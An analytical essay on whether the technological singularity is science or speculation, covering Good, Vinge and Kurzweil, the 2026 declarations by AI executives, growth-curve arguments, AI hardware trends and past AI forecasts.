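# The Technological Singularity: Science or Speculation, and How It Compares with What Human-Level AI Requires

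## What do "singularity" and "human-level AI" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for humans to foresee or control. In most versions of the prediction, researchers build an artificial intelligence about as capable as a person, machines then take over improving machines, and each generation arrives sooner than the last, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Mathematicians discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, science-fiction writers took it up later, and in 2026 the heads of several large AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was near. Advocates say the forecast rests on measured trends and a known mechanism, while critics consider it extrapolation or faith.

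The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity grows without limit or the usual equations stop working. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to technology in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) points out that von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman machines. Later writers added superhuman machines to the idea, but they did not all mean the same thing by "singularity".

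### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early.

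Three years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched a route. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with the baby Newton's only a small percentage more. People could educate this last machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The singularity in Good's sense is defined by its cause, which is machines designing better machines.

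Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, emphasized how little we could foresee or understand beyond the singularity. In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026), he wrote of a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with animals, which can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. On this view, machines that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from animals, and we should expect to understand them about as well as animals understand us. Vinge thought science-fiction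 writers had felt the effect first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe.

Vinge considers superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thinks there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and wonders whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. The limit on prediction seems much more plausible for the strong kind, since people have at least some idea of what a very fast human would do.

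The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave "singularity" its most popular meaning in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that information technologies improve exponentially, that people will gradually merge with the machines they build, and that the non-biological part of human intelligence will eventually far exceed the biological part. He uses the word for the period in which this growth transforms human life.

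Kurzweil's singularity does not mean that some quantity becomes infinite, though readers often take it that way. His curves are exponential. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its own size (dx/dt = kx), then x = x₀e^(kt), which is finite at every date. Growth must be steeper to reach infinity at a finite date T. For example, dx/dt = kx² gives x = 1/(k(T − t)), which has no finite value at t = T. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book's reasoning about exponential growth, Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing. Densities there are large but not infinite. He thinks seeing past the historical singularity is also difficult, but possible to a degree.

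He also granted that this growth is smooth, that an exponential looks the same at every point, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". Only the effect on the world changes. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the later one had far greater consequences.

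This definition is defensible, but if the curve looks the same everywhere, it can't fix the date of the singularity, and somebody has to judge when the effects have become large enough. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, pointed out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so feeling that we are at the critical moment is no evidence that we are.

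The three meanings also conflict, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, observed in 2007. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of self-improving machines. But the trends should bend sharply upward at that point if Good was right, and nobody can extend them past it with any confidence if Vinge was.

### Where human-level AI comes in

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good called an ultraintelligent machine. Some people set the bar higher. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, speaks of AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. These definitions use "roughly" and "nearly"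 because researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either concept.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is a sharp, sustained acceleration in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Self-sustaining acceleration is a more demanding notion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

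Human-level AI and the singularity are easy to conflate, and Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that people who promote AI do so deliberately. Getting from one to the other requires an argument. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that matches a competent engineer at every desk job. This effectively gives the world more engineers, and how many depends on what each copy costs to run. If a copy costs more than a salary, research hardly speeds up. If copies are cheap, the supply of chips and the time experiments take may still limit research, or the remaining problems may get harder faster than the number of researchers grows. Human-level AI could then change the economy a great deal without any runaway. Whether Good's inference holds despite these possibilities is a separate question.

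Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would soon follow human-level AI. If people can create human equivalence in a machine, he wrote, "there is little doubt that beings more intelligent can be constructed shortly thereafter". But his definition also allows a singularity without human-level AI. Besides intelligent computers, he listed large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect as possible routes. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI. Human-level AI is therefore not enough for a singularity and, on Vinge's account, not strictly necessary, though it is the step on the most discussed route.

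Self-improvement needs similar care, because the word covers achievements of very different size. Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, sets out several:

- AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It got better within a learning framework that its human designers had fixed.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. Some of the changes also make it better at finding later ones.
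- AlphaEvolve proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some that serve to train the language model underneath it.

All of these systems improve themselves in some sense, but he argues that none comes close to demonstrating a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Crowcroft is even more dismissive. He accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age.

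The singularity claim, then, is really several claims:

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. It will arrive by a stated date.
3. It will improve itself, in the sense that it does the research behind its successors.
4. The improvement will accelerate, and will go on accelerating.
5. The result will exceed human prediction.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A forecaster, for example, may be wrong about the date and right about everything else. Building human-level AI would settle the possibility claim, but we would learn much less from it about acceleration. Someone who gives each claim, say, an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the whole list only about 33% (five 0.8s multiplied together). Vinge would have put the chance of going beyond human equivalence, once people had reached it, near 100%, and much of his disagreement with the sceptics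 is about that number.

People try to build such machines from the top down or from the bottom up. In the top-down approach, they write down knowledge, rules and reasoning procedures. In the bottom-up approach, they let intelligence arise from many simple units through learning, evolution or copied brain structure. Bottom-up work therefore includes learning networks, simple insect-like robots and computer simulations of brains, which have little else in common.

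### The declarations of 2026

Loose definitions did little harm while the singularity lay decades off. They matter more now that prominent people say it has arrived.

Leaders of AI companies announced the singularity gradually. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and an AI company, placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and that June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said we were past the event horizon. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of the "foothills of the singularity", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* recounts. That summer Musk declared that the singularity was here, citing AI systems that had broken into outside computer systems and solved open problems in mathematics. Altman said the same within weeks, though he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point.

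Musk went further in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he had produced it with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post.

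The status of the proof was still changing at that point. On 23 November, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize would stay unclaimed until mathematicians had read the proof. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called the proof machine-verified, which would mean that a computer program had checked every logical step. Such a check is strong evidence, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement.

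If the proof is right, it would be among the most impressive things a machine has helped to do, and hard to reconcile with the view that these systems only repeat what they have read. But it would be evidence of superhuman ability in one field, with a human collaborator. Superintelligence requires superhuman ability in nearly all intellectual work, and a singularity also requires acceleration. Musk's two sentences conflate these. VentureBeat partly distinguished them. It said this is no "post-human Singularity", because human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Both judgements can be true only if the threshold falls short of the singularity.

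On the same day as Musk's claim, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models are clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He said the remaining obstacles are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. His forecast is about self-improvement and is more definite than Musk's.

The replies to the declarations disagree with one another almost as much as with the executives. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to Musk on grounds of breadth. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) gives his answer: there is still no car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, a task most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. Other users replied that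 the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies weaken the driving example. They do less against the robots, or against the general point that present systems are very good at some things and poor at others. (LeCun also has a longer technical case about what language models lack.)

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", and that we imagine AI systems as minds catching up with ours because they talk like us. If they are right, machines cannot become "human-level" on some particular day. Defining human-level AI by the range of work it can do avoids part of this problem, since we can check tasks without ranking minds, but it leaves open how many tasks are enough.

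Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI claims, complained in the summer that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He used "singularity" in roughly Good's sense, as a step beyond AGI, and called the idea that AI had passed it "laughable". He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks as a standard for AGI, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. A confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be progress towards the last of these but not the others. Marcus also denied that technology had escaped human control, because people could still shut the systems off. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI gaining consciousness as speculative and "made up".

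The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the event horizon comparison seriously. Someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing when crossing the horizon, so it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity. He saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems lack the ability to keep learning. The Week quotes him comparing work with such a system to work with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

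Altman and Marcus can therefore both be right. Altman's smooth exponential, with large effects and no tipping point, is a singularity in roughly Kurzweil's sense. Marcus denies only that a singularity has happened in Good's sense, in which machines surpass every expert and design their own successors. More evidence about the machines will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the word "singularity" means.

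### Four tests

It helps to hold each part of the claim to the standards of an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Four of them matter most here.

The claim should specify a mechanism in steps, as Good's argument does well, so that a doubter can point to the step he rejects. The claim should also concern measurable quantities, such as the number of network nodes or the price of computing. "Intelligence" in Good's sense has no agreed unit, which weakens any argument about how fast it will grow.

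The claim should have conditions under which it would fail, and Vinge stated some. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed in 1993, or if the philosophical objections to machine minds are sound, there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work behind it, and nothing would ever "wake up".

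Finally, there should be a record of past predictions to score. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Musk's November post meets none of these standards, but it could still be true. He could fix this by naming the system and the range of tasks he means. The event-horizon version is harder to fix because, if nobody can notice the crossing, critics can't check an advocate's claim that it happened in any given year.

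## Does the record of accelerating technology support a singularity?

Kurzweil offers far more data for his version of the singularity than Good or Vinge did for theirs. He claims that technology improves exponentially across successive paradigms, meaning basic methods such as computing with vacuum tubes, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. His data mainly cover the price of computing and the timing of great events in the history of life and technology, and the data on price are much better.

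### The price of computing

The mechanism behind the law is positive feedback. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that an evolutionary process uses its existing methods to create the next ones, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, which further speeds its progress. Any single method eventually exhausts its potential, and a new one replaces it.

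To show this for computing, he took 49 famous calculators and computers and plotted how many instructions per second each delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The series starts with the calculating devices of the 1890 US census and continues through machines that used relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these five technologies.

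Kurzweil's plot of computing per dollar curves upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. According to the formula he fitted, $1,000 bought more than 10¹⁴ times as much computing in 2000 as in 1900.

He also offers a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, and both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(gt)W. Its solution is W = W₀exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil prints simplifies to an exponential in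 t², which is slower, but his equations do lead to the double one.)

Kurzweil's model shows that his mechanism could produce the curve he observes, but this depends heavily on the assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge (dW/dt = k√W), knowledge would grow roughly as t². Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. That may well describe the twentieth century, but nothing in the model shows that each new piece of knowledge will remain as useful as the last.

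The chart measures the price of arithmetic, but not software, electricity use or what people do with the arithmetic. It plots famous machines, which were probably among the better ones of their day, though this can't matter much across fourteen orders of magnitude. A change of unit matters more, because from 2000 onwards Kurzweil's projection counts the simple operations of neural networks, which he thinks are at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He estimates that this factor equals about six years of progress.

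His 2005 book adds logarithmic plots for memory chips, disk storage, genetic databases, internet hosts and more. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he seems to have cherry-picked them, since plenty of technologies have violated the law and he doesn't mention any. The objection seems fair, because a law about a whole class of technologies needs a rule for choosing examples before anyone has looked at their curves. One of the plots shows processor clock speeds, which largely levelled off around the time the book came out. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, so computing per dollar kept improving. To say that the law survived, a defender therefore has to choose computing per dollar as the measure rather than clock speed.

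### The milestones

For the longer record, *The Singularity Is Near* plots a list of major events in biological and human history. Each point shows how long ago an event happened and how many years passed before the next one, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The gaps range from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

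Kurzweil says this line doesn't depend on his own choice of events. He overlays fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and all show roughly the same acceleration. He also plots 28 clusters of events, or "canonical milestones", that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had made by merging thirteen lists.

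Lists of milestones favor recent events because people know more about them and care more about them. Suppose a historian gives each timescale about the same attention, and so picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between her events are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's plot. A historian with the same habits in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero at 1500. Using fifteen lists does not help much, because averaging removes errors that differ from list to list, and these compilers share the bias of looking back from nearly the same date.

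Some of the acceleration is almost certainly real. As Kurzweil points out, fifty thousand years ago not much happened in a thousand years, and no plausible choice of events would change that. But a forecast for this century depends mostly on the last few points, which the selection effect distorts most.

Modis accepts the milestones but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are about equally important, each adds complexity ΔC = I/ΔT, where I is their constant importance and ΔT is the time until the next milestone. By this definition, milestones that come closer together each add more complexity.

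Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these values. Both described the past about equally well, except at the most recent point. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas the bell curve predicted the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis saw no event since the 1990s on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy and concluded that the exponential had failed.

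Modis was right to test the curve against dates, but the test is weaker than it looks because it depends on which milestones are counted. Someone else might have included the smartphone or gene editing. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis himself counts AI as a milestone, dated 2023, and expects the next in about 2050–2052. For that paper he added a list of milestones from ChatGPT to three older lists, and he acknowledges that such lists may reflect the compiler's biases.

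There is also a mathematical problem. His exponential runs along the milestone number, not along calendar time. Gaps of about six, three, two and one years shrink so quickly that infinitely many milestones would have to fit in before roughly 2022. An exponential in calendar time is much gentler, so the missing milestones count against a steeper curve than the one Kurzweil claims. (The steeper kind does fit the old milestones better. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a curve which becomes infinite in 2029 fits them almost perfectly, though he expects the pace to slow around that date.)

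The milestones are too unreliable to support either forecast. The computing data are more reliable, and the main question about them is whether the trend will continue.

### Is the trend a law?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the record of accelerating technology might not support a singularity. They wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that laws like it "work until they don't". We can infer little about the future from a past regularity unless we know what keeps it going.

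In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen by comparing his own law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single particle in a gas, but the gas as a whole has very predictable properties. Likewise, nobody can predict which research project will succeed or which company will fail, but their combined results may still follow a smooth curve.

This answers part of the objection, because a regularity can be reliable without being a basic law of physics. But the analogy is weak where Kurzweil needs it most. A gas contains an enormous number of particles, and physicists can repeat the experiment as often as they like and know why the averages come out as they do. They also know when the simple gas laws fail, such as at very high pressure. Computing has only one history, and its engineers read the same journals and compete for the same customers. If silicon runs into a physical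 obstacle, it will affect all of them at once, and their errors won't cancel out.

Modis's main objection is that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, or logistic curve, in which the rate depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much room is left. For example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially until they begin to run out of grass. The equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M), where x is the growth so far and M is the ceiling. While x is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential.

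For example, we can compare a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with two S-curves that begin with practically the same growth rate but level off at 1,000 and 1,000,000.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | about 512,000 |

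After five years the first two curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data, so someone with only those five years of data could not tell which curve the data followed. After ten years one curve is twice the other. With the higher ceiling, even ten years of data would not be enough to tell the curves apart.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tabulates how the gap between an exponential and an S-curve widens. If growth has covered a fraction p of the way to its ceiling, the exponential is too high by p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the error is 15%, which he thinks most people would notice. In one of his real cases, US oil production, an exponential fits the cumulative total from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and the two diverge only after that.

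He then argues that by the time a growing technology has a serious impact on society, it has usually reached 7 to 13% of its ceiling. If so, at most about a fourteenfold increase remains, which is far too little for a singularity. This step seems much less convincing because it relies on a handful of cases and on a judgement about when an impact becomes serious.

Modis's own predicted limits have not held up well either. He expected at most three more doublings under Moore's law, or a factor of eight. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson processor, had about 3 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. The H100 is a different kind of chip, but a limit on how many transistors can fit on a chip should apply to it too. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of people within a decade. By the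 early 2020s, about two-thirds of the whole world was online.

Modis knows that ceilings are hard to estimate. When he fitted an S-curve to two thousand years of world population, the uncertainty on the ceiling was up to 75% in either direction. The S-curve argument therefore shows that Kurzweil can't rule out a nearby ceiling from the shape of his curve, but also that Modis can't find one that way. Locating the ceiling requires independent knowledge of the limit, such as the amount of grass in the field or the number of atoms in a transistor.

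### Does a new paradigm always arrive?

Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He claims that a new paradigm then takes over, as had already happened four times, and that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, and pointed to carbon nanotubes and several other candidates.

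Modis replies that a series of small S-curves can itself be part of a larger one. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and each wave looked like a fresh start, but the number of elements to find was limited. Italy built its railways in three waves, and their growth also reached a limit.

Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but calculates that we won't approach that limit this century. The two therefore agree that the overall curve eventually flattens, but disagree about how high it rises first. The ultimate physical limits are very far away, which supports Kurzweil's view. But engineers also need a practical way to keep improving the technology at a price customers will pay, and a distant limit doesn't guarantee that one exists.

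Four successful transitions between computing technologies are some evidence that a fifth will succeed, though four is a small number. The fifth has so far gone less smoothly than Kurzweil expected. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Manufacturers have stacked memory in layers, which partly fulfils his forecast of three-dimensional circuits, but otherwise they have mostly kept improving silicon and designed specialised chips for graphics and AI.

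### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, doubts that technology as a whole has been accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compares his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in that time. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less progress than she did. He considers computing the great exception. He also makes an exception for reproductive technologies such as the birth-control pill, but sees no acceleration in them.

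His list is as hand-picked as Kurzweil's, and someone else could write a longer one for the years since 1956. But he is asking about technology's effect on people's lives, while Kurzweil's best data concern the price of calculation. Both can be right, because computing may have improved very quickly while medicine, transport and energy did not. In that case, exponential growth in computing would be poor evidence about technology in general.

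Nordmann thinks that even if technology has accelerated, the singularity is a "simple-minded" extrapolation of an existing pattern. His example is devices that let people send signals to a computer directly from the brain. Users could transmit 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some enthusiasts projected that by 2020 the method would be as fast as speech. They did not account for how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit. Getting around that would require knowing much more about how thoughts relate to brain activity, and the two measurements don't show how quickly anyone will learn this.

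He also argues that Moore's law partly caused the progress it describes, because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it. If so, the law holds for as long as companies can afford that research. Kurzweil reasonably replies that computing had been improving exponentially for decades before Moore's law. But it was improving more slowly then, so the road map could still explain some of the later speed.

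Nordmann also accuses believers in the singularity of wishful thinking. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in future technology to his wish to bring back his father, who died of a heart attack at 57. This motive is a reason to check Kurzweil's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

### AI hardware in the 2020s

The amount of computing used to train the largest models, the trend that matters most for AI today, has risen far faster than the price of computing has fallen. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimated that training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar was improving by only about 30% a year.

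At 30% a year, doubling takes about 2.6 years. That is slower than the rate Kurzweil found for the 1950s and 1960s, and his formula implies a doubling time of under a year by now. The comparison isn't perfect, because Epoch's figure is for arithmetic of fixed precision, and AI developers have also gained a lot of speed by using less precise arithmetic. But those gains can't continue for long, because precision can only be reduced so far. Growth has remained exponential, but the growth rate does not seem to have kept rising, as it would in a double exponential.

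Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from buying more chips and running them for longer. Epoch estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would go from $100 million to $8 billion in five years and to over $600 billion in ten. Even very rich companies will have to slow down before costs get that high.

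Electricity is a similar constraint, because training runs have been growing much faster than chips have been getting more efficient. Epoch thought power supply and chip manufacturing were the most likely bottlenecks before 2030, although it expected several more years of growth to be feasible. This is consistent with Kurzweil's model, which includes growing spending as a separate term. But a large part of the recent trend depends on investors' willingness to pay, and that part will stop well before it reaches physical limits. Growth would then slow towards the much lower rate at which computing per dollar improves.

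### Why an exponential in hardware is not a singularity

Even if the trend continues, it will not reach a vertical asymptote. As Kurzweil grants, a double exponential is finite at every date, just as a plain exponential is.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in the next fourteen years, and then the same amount in the following seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess continues the sequence, halving the time at each step. After fifteen steps, which take less than thirty years in total, the world goes through a twentieth century's worth of change in about eight hours. Bess considers this absurd and sees it as the result of applying exponentials uncritically to history.

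But Kurzweil's stated assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, doesn't produce Bess's sequence. With smooth growth, the first twenty years' worth of progress takes about 12.5 years, the next 6.6, the next 4.5 and the next 3.4. The times shrink but don't keep halving, so progress doesn't become infinitely fast within a few decades, and the eight-hour century would arrive only in the 2140s. The forecast is still extraordinary, and there are good reasons to doubt that the rate will keep doubling for so long.

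A second gap in the argument is that nobody knows how much intelligence a given increase in computing power produces. Suppose a system gains ten points on some test each time its developers use ten times as much computing. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only linear growth in test scores. If some ability instead appears suddenly once a system is large enough, the same exponential growth could produce a jump. Kurzweil's chart is compatible with both, because it contains no measurements of what the machines could do.

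Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and expects the software to come largely from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought this unlikely by 2045 because it would require a massive acceleration in brain science, and he expected the brain to get harder to understand the more deeply it was studied (the "complexity brake"). Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer, argues in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* that chip makers were close to fitting as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, but neuroscientists had meanwhile learned that a single neuron does far more than a transistor. Estimates of the hardware needed to match a brain can therefore rise even as hardware improves.

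## How have dated forecasts turned out?

Researchers have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and by most accounts every date that has come due has passed without it. These misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because until human-level AI arrives, every forecast that has come due must have failed and everyone who said "not yet" must have been right. How people arrived at their dates matters more, as does their accuracy on narrower questions that already have an answer.

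### Early promises

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed this and four other predictions and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

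Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

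The chess forecast is the most useful of these because it had a clear test. Simon was right that a computer could beat the world champion, but it took forty years instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it could only play chess. One case is not enough to work out how much to adjust his twenty-year forecast for "any work".

Simon and Minsky may not have been typical of their field either. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI was more than forty years away. People who expect something soon have more reason to announce it, and journalists have more reason to quote them, so the famous predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

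Vinge gave a range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, which is better practice than naming a single year. The early end has held up, unlike Simon's and Good's dates, and the late end is still open. But Vinge attached no probability to the range, and people will need to agree on what counts as superhuman before they can score the forecast.

### Kurzweil's dates and the Turing test bet

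Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He derives both dates from the trend in computing per dollar, with an allowance for software. He projects that by 2045 the hardware people produce will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* raises the question of why Kurzweil places the singularity at a factor of a billion. The changes he expects in the early 2030s already seem profound enough to qualify, so 2045 is at best an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. He also counts the hardware made in a given year instead of the total in use, but this error is minor. If production doubles every year, all the hardware ever made comes to about twice the latest year's output, so correcting the error moves the date by only a year.

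The 2029 date is much easier to test, because Kurzweil bet on it. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one will. In the test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) presents it as the first of a series.

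The bet's terms are much stricter than those of most published Turing tests. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the interview rules. Three judges each question one computer and three human "foils" for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three foils. Only the test that Long Now arranges can settle the bet.

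Kurzweil has not claimed an early win. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

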